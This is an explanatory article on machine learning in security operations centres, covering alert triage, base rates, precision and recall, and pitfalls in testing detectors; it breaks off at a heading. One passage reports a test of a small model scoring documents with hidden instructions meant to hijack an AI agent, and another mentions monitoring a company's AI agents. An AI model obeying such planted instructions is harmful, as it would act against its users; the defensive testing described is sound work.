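# Keeping machine learning reliable in security operations: testing, human oversight and analyst feedback

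## How security teams use machine learning

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that monitors an organisation's computers, networks and user accounts and responds to attacks on them. Much of its work is handling alerts, which are reports from detection tools that some activity may be an attack. Most alerts turn out to be harmless. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), a study of automated alert handling, reports that large operations receive tens of thousands of alerts a day and that only a negligible fraction point to a confirmed compromise. No team can read that many closely, so SOCs use machine learning at almost every step of their work. Machine learning is software that infers its rules from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote.

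SOCs usually arrange their analysts in tiers. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes tier 1 analysts, who are often junior, as responsible for triage, the first examination of an alert. They either close the alert because it needs no action or escalate it to a colleague for fuller investigation. Tier 2 analysts investigate escalated alerts and repair the damage. Tier 3 analysts, the most experienced, handle major incidents and search for attackers. The least experienced staff, or software standing in for them, therefore make the largest number of decisions.

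### One alert, from log to training data

Suppose an employee in the finance department signs in to company email from a hotel, on a new laptop. The sign-in service records the account, time, network address, device and browser in a log. That record goes into a security information and event management system (SIEM), a searchable store of logs from across the organisation. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites practitioner reports that a large company's SIEM takes in tens to hundreds of billions of events a day.

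A detector now examines the record. One such detector, Microsoft's "unfamiliar sign-in properties", stores each user's past sign-ins and raises an alert when a new one has an address, location, device or browser that is unfamiliar for that user. It stays off for a new account during a learning period of at least five days, because there is no history to compare with. The hotel network and the new laptop are both unfamiliar, so the detector raises an alert. The alert means only that this sign-in is unlike the earlier ones, and a thief with a stolen password could have produced the same record.

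Other software then groups related alerts into an incident and places it in a queue. Its position matters a great deal because teams don't resolve every incident. *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale* (Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim, 2026) cites earlier work in which large organisations saw up to 232 incidents a day and never resolved 51% of them.

If an analyst does reach the incident, she might check whether the employee had a trip booked, whether the laptop is on the company's inventory, and what the account did after signing in. Here everything fits, and she records a verdict. Microsoft gives administrators three choices for a risky sign-in:

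- "Confirm compromised" records a true positive, a real attack that the detector caught.
- "Confirm safe" records a false positive, an alert that called harmless activity an attack, and similar sign-ins should then stop counting as risky.
- "Dismiss" is for a benign trigger: the rule matched correctly, but the cause is legitimate at that site, as with a penetration test that the company ordered. Similar sign-ins should go on raising alerts.

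The hotel sign-in was unfamiliar, but it did come from the employee, so two careful analysts could choose different buttons, with opposite effects on the detector. A wrong choice can also do lasting harm. Confirming a whole user as safe, rather than a single sign-in, puts the account back into learning mode. If that works as it does for new accounts, an analyst who mistakenly clears a stolen account switches this detector off for that account, and the thief's habits become part of what counts as normal.

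An analyst's verdict is finally added to a training set, where it serves as a label, the recorded answer from which a model learns. *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (Freitas and Gharib, 2024) describes a pipeline that does this. Every week it collects the verdicts that customers' analysts gave to incidents: true positive, false positive or benign positive (Microsoft's term for a benign trigger). If the alerts in one incident have different verdicts, the pipeline uses the majority verdict and counts a tie as a true positive. It discards incidents with no verdict, trains a model on the rest, and every fifteen minutes uses the model to recommend verdicts for new incidents. Analysts see a recommendation only when the model's confidence passes a threshold meant to keep recommendations right 90% of the time. At this threshold, the model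 covers 41% of incidents. The pipeline creates a feedback loop, because past verdicts shape the recommendations analysts see, and their responses to those recommendations can become training data.

### Detectors, filters and triage agents

Machine learning does three different jobs along this path, and each one depends on human judgement at a different point.

Detectors work on raw activity, and Rhode (2023), in *AI for Security*, divides them by how they learn. A supervised detector trains on labelled examples, which suits it to recognising malicious email, malicious software and hostile network traffic. An unsupervised detector needs no labels and flags departures from normal behaviour in a network, a user or a running program. The choice mostly affects when experts do their work. Supervised learning requires expensive expert labels before it can start, while an unsupervised detector is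 cheap to set up, but a person must then decide whether each anomaly is dangerous.

Filters and rankers work on alerts that already exist. A filter removes alerts before anyone sees them. Ndichu and colleagues find that filters are commonly trained on analysts' past triage decisions, together with facts such as the alert's type, its source and the importance of the machine concerned. Suppressing a real alert can let an intruder stay, which is much worse than wasting a few minutes on a harmless one. Ndichu and colleagues therefore describe the design goal as suppressing as many alerts as possible while keeping the share of real attacks lost under a fixed limit, typically 2% in production. *CORTEX* (2025) describes one system, AACT, that imitates analysts' actions to close harmless alerts without a person ("auto-closing" them) and escalate critical ones. The weakness of imitation is that if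 analysts habitually close some type of alert unread, the filter learns to close that type too.

A ranker reorders the queue of incidents without removing any. Microsoft's, which tens of thousands of customers use, scores each incident by its components, such as which detector fired, which attack technique it matched and whether a critical machine is involved. It does not learn from triage verdicts. Components that are rare across all customers add more to the score, repeats add less and less, and security researchers reduce the weight of components they know to be noisy. In a test, experts who could not see the scores ordered the queues of 1,000 organisations by hand. On average, 92.8% of the ranker's top ten matched the experts' choice, against 52.1% for ordering by severity. That is a strong result for deciding what to look at first, but the ranker does not judge whether an incident is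 a real attack. Freitas and colleagues note that it also cannot surface an attack that never became an incident. Every tool that works from the detectors' output has the same limit.

Triage agents are the newest of the three. A triage agent is a language model that starts from one alert, queries security tools such as the SIEM for related evidence, and then closes or escalates the alert or proposes doing so. A conventional filter decides using only the fields it receives, whereas an agent can check whether the hotel sign-in came before a burst of downloads. However, the agent can also search in the wrong place or misread what it finds.

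Microsoft Defender includes such an agent, which is generally available for emails that users report as malicious and in preview for certain cloud and identity alerts. The agent resolves alerts that it classifies as false positives and leaves the incident open for an analyst when it classifies an alert as malicious. It writes out its reasons in both cases.

### Counting right and wrong verdicts

All three kinds of system make the same two mistakes, and the standard measures come from counting them. Freitas and Gharib publish counts for their grading model in one region. Merging their false positives and benign positives into a single "harmless" class gives this table:

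| | Model's verdict: attack | Model's verdict: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts' grade: attack | 929 (true positives) | 220 (false negatives) | 1,149 |
| Analysts' grade: harmless | 128 (false positives) | 7,883 (true negatives) | 8,011 |
| Total | 1,057 | 8,103 | 9,160 |

A false negative is a missed attack. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are attacks, here 88% (929 out of 1,057). Recall is the share of attacks that the model flags, here 81% (929 out of 1,149). The model's overall accuracy of 96% is less informative than it looks, because a model that labeled every incident harmless would be right in 87% of cases.

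The model Freitas and Gharib describe misgraded 220 of 1,149 real attacks, or 19%. They call such errors "rare", at 2.4%, which is correct as a share of all 9,160 incidents. Anyone deciding whether to let the model close incidents needs the 19% figure, though these errors are less serious when the model advises analysts, as it does in the paper. Precision figures also need care when applied to a different setting. Attacks made up an eighth of these graded incidents but are far rarer in a raw stream of alerts, and precision falls steeply as attacks get rarer.

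The rows of the table are also imperfect, because "attack" and "harmless" are analysts' judgments, which can be wrong. An intrusion that both the analyst and the model mistook for harmless activity is counted among the 7,883 true negatives and improves the score.

### Where nobody checks

A system of this kind is reliable if its verdicts are accurate at the site where it runs, stay accurate over time, and go wrong in ways that someone notices. A good test score is evidence mainly of the first condition, and only if the test data resemble the site's own. Sites can differ greatly. *HESP* (2026) reports that in the public data set Microsoft drew from its customers' graded incidents, the identity of the organisation alone accounts for about two-thirds of the uncertainty in the grade, and several large organisations give every incident the same grade. Accuracy can also fall after the test, as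 new detectors, new software and new attackers arrive.

The third condition depends on where feedback enters the path, and many cases produce none. Analysts give no verdict on activity that no detector flags or on incidents they never reach. Incidents they close without a grade drop out of the training set, which Freitas and Gharib acknowledge as a source of bias. Even Microsoft's ranker currently runs without corrections from its users. Its designers built and tested a mechanism that lets customers turn components up or down, but have not switched it on. They also found that users kept the default order in 97.4% of 354,403 sessions. They rightly treat this only as a sign of adoption, since people keep default settings for many reasons. It does mean that users would seldom re-sort the list when an incident is badly ranked.

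The most serious gap is that nobody routinely reviews the alerts a triage agent closes automatically. If the agent escalates a harmless email, an analyst will see the mistake and can correct it. But when it closes a real phishing email, the case leaves the queue, and the mistake is found only if someone happens to check or the attack is detected elsewhere. Analysts will therefore mostly correct unnecessary escalations, and an agent that learned only from those corrections would learn to escalate less.

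Analysts can give Microsoft's agent feedback only on email alerts, and doing so is optional. When an analyst changes one of the agent's verdicts, the system records the reason for audit, but the agent learns from it only if the analyst explicitly chooses to teach it. The agent's performance page includes its daily activity, mean time to triage and use of computing capacity, none of which would look worse if the agent began wrongly closing alerts about real attacks.

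### How widely teams use it, and what goes wrong

The broadest recent evidence on use comes from two surveys by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. Both rely on practitioners' answers, and neither measured how well any system performed. In *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026), which had 444 respondents, 79% of security operations centres (SOCs) used AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% had built them into a defined workflow.

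The other survey, of 536 security and IT practitioners, is about AI in particular (SANS Institute, 2026). Of the respondents, 27% described their deployment as mature production, and 63% reported significant shortcomings in how AI detects or responds to threats, up from 45% a year earlier. The full report, *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026), puts active use at 78%, up from 50% in 2025. The most common complaints were false positives, trouble recognising new threats, and confident output that is wrong. About two-thirds of respondents said that an AI tool had sent their team in the wrong direction at least once in the past year, and 9% said more than twenty times.

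Dave Shackleford, a SANS instructor quoted in the report, thinks complaints rose because teams are now running AI at a scale that exposes its flaws, not because the tools got worse. His explanation fits the jump in use, but the survey data are not enough to confirm it. Every respondent's organisation was already using AI or planning to, so the 78% figure does not represent all organisations. The sponsors include Microsoft, Google and other companies that sell security products.

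Respondents' trust also varies by task. Asked where they would be confident in an AI decision with no human involved, 49% chose classifying threats, 37% chose alert triage and 30% chose confirming that a threat is real. The last two answers are somewhat inconsistent, since closing an alert during triage also means judging whether the threat is real.

The answers about measurement matter most for reliability. To judge whether AI is working, 45% of respondents track savings in time and cost, and 41% track the reduction in false-positive alerts. A filter can improve both figures by closing more alerts of every kind, including those for real attacks. Of the respondents, 37% track precision and only 25% track recall, the only one of these measures that falls when a system misses attacks. Bromiley warns that a team that tracks only efficiency may not notice missed attacks until an incident reveals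 them.

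## How rare attacks make most alarms false

Freitas and Gharib's grading model reached 88% precision on a set of incidents in which one in eight was an attack. If only one alert in 10,000 belonged to an attack and the model's error rates stayed the same, its precision would be about 0.5%. The drop would come entirely from the change in the base rate, which is the share of alerts that belong to real attacks.

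### From the base rate to precision

Precision depends on the base rate, on recall, and on the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless alerts that a filter flags by mistake. Take a stream of N alerts with base rate b. It holds N × b attack alerts, and a filter with recall r flags N × b × r of them. It also holds N × (1 − b) harmless alerts, and a filter with false-positive rate f flags N × (1 − b) × f of those. Precision is the first count of flagged alerts divided by the sum of both, and N cancels:

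precision = (r × b) / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. Here the evidence is the flag.

Suppose a SOC receives 50,000 alerts a day and 5 of them belong to attacks, a base rate of 0.01%. Its filter has 95% recall and a 2% false-positive rate. On an average day it does this:

| | Attack alerts | Harmless alerts | Total |
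|---|---|---|---|
| Arrive | 5 | 49,995 | 50,000 |
| Pass to analysts | 4.75 | 1,000 | 1,005 |
| Closed | 0.25 | 48,995 | 48,995 |

Only 0.47% of the alerts that reach an analyst are real. At ten minutes per alert, an analyst would spend 167 hours, or about 21 eight-hour shifts, reviewing them all to find fewer than five real ones.

Raising recall to 100% would increase precision only slightly, to 0.50%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would help far more. The filter would then pass 55 alerts, about nine hours' work, but precision would still be only 8.7%. For half the flagged alerts to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500.

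People use "false positives" for two different percentages, which causes a lot of confusion. The first filter has a false-positive rate of 2%, meaning it raises an alarm on 2% of all harmless alerts, yet 99.5% of its alarms are false. Analysts never see most of the harmless alerts counted in the false-positive rate.

Axelsson applied this argument to attack detection in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). The fallacy is judging a test by its error rates while forgetting how rare the condition is. Axelsson imagined a small site that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving ten records, so that 2 records in 100,000 are hostile. A detector that caught every hostile record would still need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms would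 be real.

Axelsson worried more about analysts' trust in the alarms than about the hours needed to check them. Studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested to him that people stop trusting an alarm well before half its warnings are false. Nobody had yet run such experiments in computer security, so he was extrapolating. Loss of trust could make the 8.7% filter fail even though one or two people could read its whole output.

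### What a real queue contains

Axelsson had to assume a base rate, but Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, measured one at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a research centre at the University of Illinois. They collected 115 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022, along with the SOC's forensic reports on successful attacks. The SOC averaged 134,000 alerts a day up to August 2020 and 24,000 a day from December 2020, by which time it had improved its rules and begun blocking some hostile addresses automatically.

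Yang and colleagues sorted the 14.4 million alerts of the second period by cause:

| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True attack: the attacker got in or did damage | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Attack attempt: hostile activity that failed | 3,948,645 | 27% |
| Benign trigger: a correct match with a legitimate cause | 7,057,012 | 49% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 24% |

The shares of attempts and benign triggers are minimums because the researchers counted only clear cases. The unknown quarter could include more of both, as well as false alarms and attacks that the SOC missed.

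Nearly all of the attempts in the second row were scans, in which an outsider probes many machines for a way in. Counting them as attacks gives a base rate of 27%, which removes the problem of rare attacks, but counting only successful attacks gives a rate about 3,500 times lower. A precision figure therefore means little unless its author says what counts as an attack.

Even 0.01% overstates how often this SOC saw an intrusion. Three attacks produced all 1,114 alerts, and one of them produced 1,101. In that case, an attacker got into a database server through a username that had no password. The network monitor raised no alert until after the break-in, when the attacker used the server to scan other machines. The alerts then continued for about three and a half hours, until an analyst disconnected the server. The other two attacks produced 13 alerts between them, roughly one in a million.

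The network alerts did not reveal 4 of the 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022. All four involved compromised user accounts, and the SOC learned of them from users or from other parties and tools. No filter placed after the network monitor could have recovered them. The sample is small, so a standard 95% confidence interval for the missed share is wide, from about 11% to 69%.

Yang and colleagues don't expect their figures to hold for every SOC. Outside researchers around the world connect to this centre's open network, which makes hostile connections harder to pick out than behind a company firewall. The data also leave out alerts from software on the machines themselves, which might have caught some of the four.

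*Ruling the Unruly* (Teuwen, Zambon and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial check on the 0.01% figure. It covers about 30 million network alerts from two customers of a commercial SOC over 390 days, during which the SOC reported 42 incidents, or about one for every 700,000 alerts. That ratio isn't directly comparable with 0.01%, because one incident can raise many alerts and the total includes alerts from rules that the SOC had suppressed as too noisy. More than 28 million of the alerts came from a large educational institution, which is unlike a typical company. Both studies still find that real intrusions are extremely rare among network alerts.

 

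*The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a study of how detection rules change, follows Axelsson in attributing the many false alarms to the low base rate of attacks rather than to poor rules. Rule quality still affects the workload. Teuwen and colleagues found that a minority of rules raised most of the alerts, and that rules which fail to separate successful attacks from unsuccessful ones create significantly more work for analysts. Better rules lower the false-positive rate, sometimes by a lot, but they don't change the number of intrusions.

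### False alarms and benign triggers

In the largest category that Yang and colleagues found, the rules had mostly worked as intended. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, explain why analysts care about this. They surveyed 20 practitioners and then interviewed 21 in seven SOCs. Their title echoes one analyst's remark that "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives", which was an impression rather than a measurement. When asked what counted as a false positive, some participants separated false alarms, which have no security-related event behind them, from benign triggers. For example, a rule that flags outdated versions of Java will constantly produce benign triggers at a company that still depends on old Java software.

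False alarms and correct but unnecessary alerts need different remedies. A better rule or model can remove a false alarm. The Java rule is already right, and recognizing its alerts as unnecessary takes knowledge of the site, such as which old systems the company has decided to keep or who ordered last night's scan. Rewriting the rule for everyone would hide the same weakness from companies that want to know about it. The distinction also affects how people judge a tool, since "99% false positives" suggests a broken product when most of those alerts may be correct matches. It matters for training too, because a single "harmless" label would cover both cases.

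The boundary is not always clear. One interviewee described a customer who sold a product called a drop table, presumably a folding side table. Every sale set off an alarm for an attack on the database, because "drop table" is also a database command. The rule matched the text it was written to find, but the text was a product name, so an analyst could defend either label. Yang and colleagues use the term "benign trigger" even more broadly. More than a third of their benign triggers were logging failures, which have nothing to do with attacks.

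Some production systems now distinguish false alarms from correct alerts about harmless activity. *ADR* (2026) describes a system that monitors a company's AI agents and sends suspicious sessions to analysts after two stages of filtering. The analysts marked 34% of these sessions as true positives, 17% as true but non-malicious, and 49% as false positives. The true but non-malicious cases came mainly from the company's own security testers. The 34% shows how much filtering can raise the base rate among the cases people review, but it does not measure what the first two stages discarded.

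An earlier interview study, *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019), seems to contradict this. Of the 18 analysts and managers interviewed, 15 said that false positives were not a major issue. Many more complained that they couldn't see what was on their networks (71% of the analysts and 60% of the managers). By contrast, 14 of 20 respondents in the survey by Alahmadi and colleagues agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives.

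Definitions probably account for part of the gap, because an analyst who thinks of benign triggers as correct alerts won't report them as false positives. Habit may account for more of it, since the people Kokulu and colleagues interviewed routinely corrected false positives by adjusting their tools, and a team can spend a lot of time on that without seeing it as a problem. One manager warned that tuning out every false positive would mean missing some real attacks. The complaint about visibility may even be a complaint about false positives, since an analyst without a list of the company's machines can't easily tell an approved scanner from an intruder's. Both studies were small and recruited largely through contacts, and neither measured how much time false alarms take.

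### Measuring a filter when attacks are rare

Accuracy is even less informative at these base rates than it was for the grading model. The filter in the worked example is 98% accurate, but a program that closed all 50,000 alerts unread would be 99.99% accurate. Of the alerts the filter closes, 99.9995% are closed correctly, yet it still closes an attack alert every four days on average. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026), a review of data sets for industrial control systems, found that researchers still report accuracy. The review recommends reporting false alarms per unit of time as well, which a manager can at least compare with the staff on shift.

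A more defensible measure is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. Most filters give each alert a score and flag those above a threshold. The ROC curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack alert scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

AUC gives weight to thresholds no SOC could use. If analysts can read 200 of the 50,000 alerts, they can't tolerate a false-positive rate above about 0.4%, so the other 99.6% of the horizontal axis represents more alerts than they can read. An earlier version of Axelsson's paper, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), makes the same point with a graph in which a useful detector's curve has to rise almost vertically from the lower-left corner.

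Recall within an alert budget deals with this directly. Rank the day's alerts by score, count how many the team can read, and divide the attack alerts above that line by all the attack alerts that day. Suppose two models rank the same 50,000 alerts, and the five attack alerts land in these positions:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| First attack alert | 40 | 900 |
| Second | 90 | 1,100 |
| Third | 150 | 1,300 |
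| Fourth | 190 | 1,500 |
| Fifth | 20,000 | 1,700 |
| Recall within a budget of 200 | 80% | 0% |
| AUC | 0.92 | 0.97 |

Model B has the better AUC because A's one bad miss lowers its average. But a team that reads 200 alerts would find four attack alerts with A and none with B. If the team reads 2,000, B finds more than A, so the comparison has to use the number of alerts the team can actually read. Whether the team should hire more people to read further down the list depends on how serious each kind of error is.

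Other fields with rare targets use the same measure. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) covers data in which about one transaction in a thousand is laundering. It reports recall within the top few per cent of the queue, which investigators work through from the top down.

Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, describe a ranking method that needs no training data. It moves an alert up the queue when, for instance, many alerts or several different kinds of alert occur close together on one machine. In a test set of 44 true and 9,142 false alerts, the top 10% of the queue held 43 of the true ones, against an average of 28.6 when the queue was sorted by severity. About 95% of the alerts in that top tenth were still false. The ranking also used alerts that came after the one being scored. When Uetz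 and colleagues allowed only earlier alerts, average AUC across their eight data sets fell from 0.92 to 0.75, so a team that triages alerts as they arrive should expect worse results.

Uetz and colleagues nevertheless prefer AUC as their main measure. They argue that SOCs differ in staff and alert volume, so a score that does not favour any particular review capacity is fairer. That is reasonable for researchers comparing methods in general, but a team choosing a filter for itself knows roughly how many alerts it can read. For teams that can review only a small fraction of alerts, Uetz and colleagues advise a measure that puts more weight on the highest-ranked ones.

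Whatever the budget, it is safer to measure recall by attacks than by alerts. At the supercomputing centre, a filter that passed the 1,101 alerts from the database break-in and closed the 13 from the other two intrusions would have had 98.8% recall by alerts but missed two of the three attacks.

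## Testing a detector before relying on it

Recall within an alert budget is useful only if the test resembles the work the detector will do, and many tests don't. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2022) examined 30 papers from leading security conferences and found at least three common pitfalls in every one. The two that matter most here are data snooping and spurious correlations. Data snooping means training a model on information it wouldn't have in real use. A spurious correlation is a pattern that separates attacks from harmless activity in the test data for reasons unrelated to security, often because the two sets of examples came from different places.

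A test that guards against these and some other errors has six steps:

1. Split the data by time.
2. Hold out whole sites, software sources and attack types.
3. Fix thresholds before scoring the test data.
4. Compare the detector with a trivial baseline.
5. Report recall within the alert budget.
6. Run the detector silently on live data.

The order matters. A comparison with a baseline means little, for example, if information from the test period has already leaked into training.

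### Split the data by time

The simplest way to test a model is to shuffle the data, train on most of it and score the rest. With attacks, this means the model is trained on some data from later than the examples it is tested on. A phishing campaign may send thousands of nearly identical emails over a week, and a random split puts some of them in the training set and some in the test set. The test score then includes emails from a campaign the model has already seen, although on the campaign's first morning it would have had no examples to learn from.

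Published Android malware detectors had reached scores of up to 0.99 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2019) argued that splits that mixed past and future data, and test sets with an unrealistic share of malware, commonly inflated such scores. It proposed training only on files older than every test file and keeping the share of malware in the test set realistic. It also proposed taking harmless and malicious examples from the same period, because if the malware is newer, a model can do well just by estimating a file's age.

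Ndichu and colleagues recommend testing any alert filter on a chronological split, with earlier alerts for training and later ones for testing, and reporting how performance degrades over time. A split by date can still leak later information into the training set, because analysts give their verdicts after the alerts arrive. A fair training set therefore contains only the verdicts that existed on the cut-off date.

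Researchers sometimes knowingly leak test data into training because attacks are so rare. Teuwen, Baggen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Ruleset Tuning and Data Imbalance*, tested DeepCASE, a tool that groups alerts with similar histories so that analysts can label a whole group at once. They had 24.5 million alerts from about five weeks at a working SOC, but none belonged to an incident, so they replayed ten successful attacks, which added 616 alerts. All of these fell in the test period, so the researchers copied some into the training set, which they acknowledge is data snooping. This matters little for their comparison of how DeepCASE performs on noisier and cleaner versions of the same data, because every version had the same unfair advantage. However, as they also acknowledge, the scores are not a forecast of how DeepCASE would perform in service.

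### Hold out whole sources of data

A model can pass a test split by time and still have learned the wrong thing. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) gives a clear example using 184,103 real Windows program files. The malware came from a public collection, and Canale trained on the oldest 70% of it and tested on the newest 15%. The harmless files came from open-source software, and Canale split them by package so that no package had files in both the training and test sets.

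Canale also held out one entire toolchain, the set of programs that turns source code into a runnable file. A toolchain leaves recognisable traces in everything it builds. Microsoft's compiler built all 3,634 held-out files, which included parts of Python, .NET and PowerShell. The tested model, MalConv, is a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes, here the first two megabytes.

| | Harmless files from known toolchains | Harmless files from the unseen toolchain |
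|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.999993 | 0.958 |
| Malware detected at a false-positive rate of 0.1% | 99.92% | 0% |
| Harmless files sent for further analysis (threshold 0.5) | 0.09% | 29.9% |

Despite an AUC of 0.958, the model detects no malware at any false-positive rate of 1% or below. Of the harmless files from the new toolchain, 18% scored above 0.999, so the threshold needed to flag no more than 1% of them is so high that it misses all the malware.

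The last row of the table shows the effect in practice. "Further analysis" means running a suspicious file in a sandbox, an isolated machine that records what the file does. Suppose one new file in 1,000 is malicious. With familiar software, the sandbox would receive 0.2% of all new files, and about half of those would be malware. If all the harmless software came from the new toolchain, the sandbox would receive about 30% of all new files, and only about one in 300 of those would be malware.

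Canale concludes that the model had learned to recognize toolchains as much as malicious code. The harmless training files all came from a limited set of toolchains, so in the ordinary test, being built differently was nearly as good a sign of malware as anything harmful in the code. Two other results support this. A model that only counted how often each byte value occurs reached an AUC of 0.990, so the ordinary test was very easy. A successor to MalConv that reads whole files did no better on the unseen toolchain (AUC 0.947), so the two-megabyte limit was not the cause.

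A different model, trained on structural features such as the fields in a file's header, kept an AUC of 0.9996 on the unseen toolchain and still detected 99.2% of the malware. But structural features are not safe in general. On macOS, 65% of the malware from the training period was in a format that holds versions for two kinds of processor in one file, and none of the harmless files were. A model that read only headers learned this difference and scored an AUC of 0.999 in validation. In the newest two weeks of data, only 17% of the malware used that format, and the AUC fell to 0.54, barely better than guessing. Which model learns such a shortcut depends on how the malware and harmless files collected for training happen to differ, so the only safe course is to test each model on sources held out of its training data.

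A detector should also be tested on types of attack that weren't used to tune it. Canale built a simulated company of 200 people, with 26 types of attack hidden among about 415,000 events a day. Canale wrote 16 of the types before tuning the detection rules and the other ten afterwards. The rules found 85% of the attacks of the older types but only 22% of the newer ones. The detection rate of Canale's strongest system, which combines weak signals from linked accounts and machines, fell from 97% to 30%. A team that tests only on attacks it had in mind while tuning will therefore greatly overestimate how well its detector finds new types. The size of the drop is less certain, because one person wrote both the attacks and the rules.

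Holding out a site is the hardest of the three, because few researchers have data from more than one. In *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, Ghifiardi and Rachman (2026) trained alert-ranking models at an Indonesian telecommunications company and then applied two of them, unchanged, to 237,783 alerts from a government health agency. AUC fell from above 0.7 to about 0.47. Threats made up 66% of all the agency's alerts but only 61% and 63% of the alerts the two models ranked highest, so picking alerts at random would have worked better.

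The data format probably caused most of this failure. The agency used a different SIEM, which didn't export the same fields, so Ghifiardi and Rachman had to substitute others, such as a "credibility" score for the direction of the traffic. The result shows that a vendor's figures from another customer are no guide unless the fields mean the same at both sites. It provides little evidence about whether attack patterns carry over between organisations that record the same things.

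### When the test data are wrong

Holding out sources can't reveal an error that runs through the entire data set. A well-known case is CIC-IDS2017, a public collection of simulated network traffic with about 2.8 million records, which researchers have used widely to test attack detectors. In *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen (2021) found faults in how its makers had generated the traffic, assembled packets into connections and labelled the results. For example, the software ended some connections too early and turned their last few packets into separate records. To correct the faults, they rebuilt or relabelled more than 20% of the traffic. Liu and colleagues (2022) then found more errors in this data set and in its 2018 successor.

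A detector can score well on such data by recognising the software's mistakes. Corrected versions now exist, but scores from before and after the corrections aren't comparable, and readers can't tell which version a paper used if it gives only the name "CIC-IDS2017". Ndichu and colleagues review a 2025 study that still used this data set to test a system that learns from analysts' feedback. They also point out that the data set contains network connections rather than alerts, and that no analyst ever triaged them. Before using any public data set, a team should look for published corrections and read a sample of the records.

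### Fix thresholds before scoring

If researchers choose a detector's threshold after seeing the test results, they can pick the one that happens to work best on the attacks in that test. In live use, nobody knows in advance which events are attacks, so operators have to set the threshold using earlier data.

Even recall within an alert budget can hide this error, because a program needs the correct labels to find the point in the ranking at which false positives reach ten a day. Canale checked how much this mattered by setting thresholds on three simulated companies and applying them to seven others. The best systems kept almost all their recall, but each exceeded the budget of ten false positives a day in two to four of the seven companies. Their averages across the seven ranged from 8.7 to 11.0 a day.

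Time has a similar effect. On another collection of Windows malware, Canale set a threshold to give a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The actual rate was 0.35% in one of the next eleven months and 0.62% in another, an early sign of the decline in detectors' performance after release. AUC never fell below 0.9986, so a team watching only AUC would have missed a sixfold increase in false alarms.

A threshold can also be too high, so that the detector misses attacks. *CTO* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) describes a small language model for security work that can score text without writing an answer. In one test, it scored 165 documents containing hidden instructions meant to hijack an AI agent and 70 documents without them. The AUC was 0.998, but at the threshold fixed beforehand the model caught only 21 of the 165. A lower threshold would have caught 88 with no false alarms. That threshold was chosen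 after seeing the results, so Mayoral-Vilches rightly treats the figure of 88 as diagnostic, and a fair test of the lower threshold would need new documents.

### Compare with a trivial baseline

A score means little until one knows what a very simple method would have achieved on the same data. The most striking example comes from another of Mayoral-Vilches's tests, on a public set of alerts from simulated attacks. The test part contains about 1.59 million alerts from six simulated networks. Mayoral-Vilches combined alerts of the same kind, on the same machine and within the same five minutes, into 47,064 groups, of which 1,621 carried an attack label. Each method then chose about a quarter of the groups for review:

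| Method | Attack-labelled groups kept | Attack stages found, out of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| The small model's fast score | 6.0% | 24 |
| A keyword rule | 27.3% | 24 |
| Groups with the most alerts first | 42.4% | 25 |

Choosing at random would have kept about 26% of the attack-labelled groups. The model kept far fewer, so its ranking was informative but in the wrong direction. Of the groups it selected, 0.8% had an attack label, compared with 4.4% of those it left out. A related model with 800 billion parameters, 200 times as many, kept no more than 7.8% of the attack-labelled groups.

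The models saw only the alert's name and a rough count, such as "10 to 99", with no addresses, times or neighbouring alerts, so the result is weak evidence about language models that can investigate. The gap is also smaller than it appears. Counting alerts favours noisy attacks, which fill many groups, so it found far more alerts than the models did, but from about the same number of attack stages (last column). Still, without the baseline, a reader might have taken 6.0% as a sign that the task was hard.

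Baselines can also change which system looks best. On 1,000 emails, half of them phishing, a pipeline built on the same small model had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on phishing and on legitimate email) of 92.9%. A simple rule based on domains and hosting had 91.8% but raised far fewer false alarms, wrongly flagging one of the 500 legitimate emails while the pipeline flagged 34. If 1% of a company's email were phishing, about 81% of the rule's alarms would be correct, compared with 12% of the pipeline's. The pipeline catches more phishing (93% against 84%), so the choice depends on how many alarms the team can check. The 81% is a rough estimate because it rests on a single false alarm.

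The obvious baseline for an alert filter is turning off noisy detection rules. Teuwen and colleagues found that this removed 99.6% of irrelevant alerts without machine learning, and that DeepCASE worked better on what was left. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of rule tuning, because the researchers applied filters that the SOC had written after the alerts came in. Turning off rules can also hide real attacks. Even so, a vendor who promises to remove 90% of false alarms should have to show how many remain after a week of ordinary tuning.

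### One field that nearly matched the verdicts

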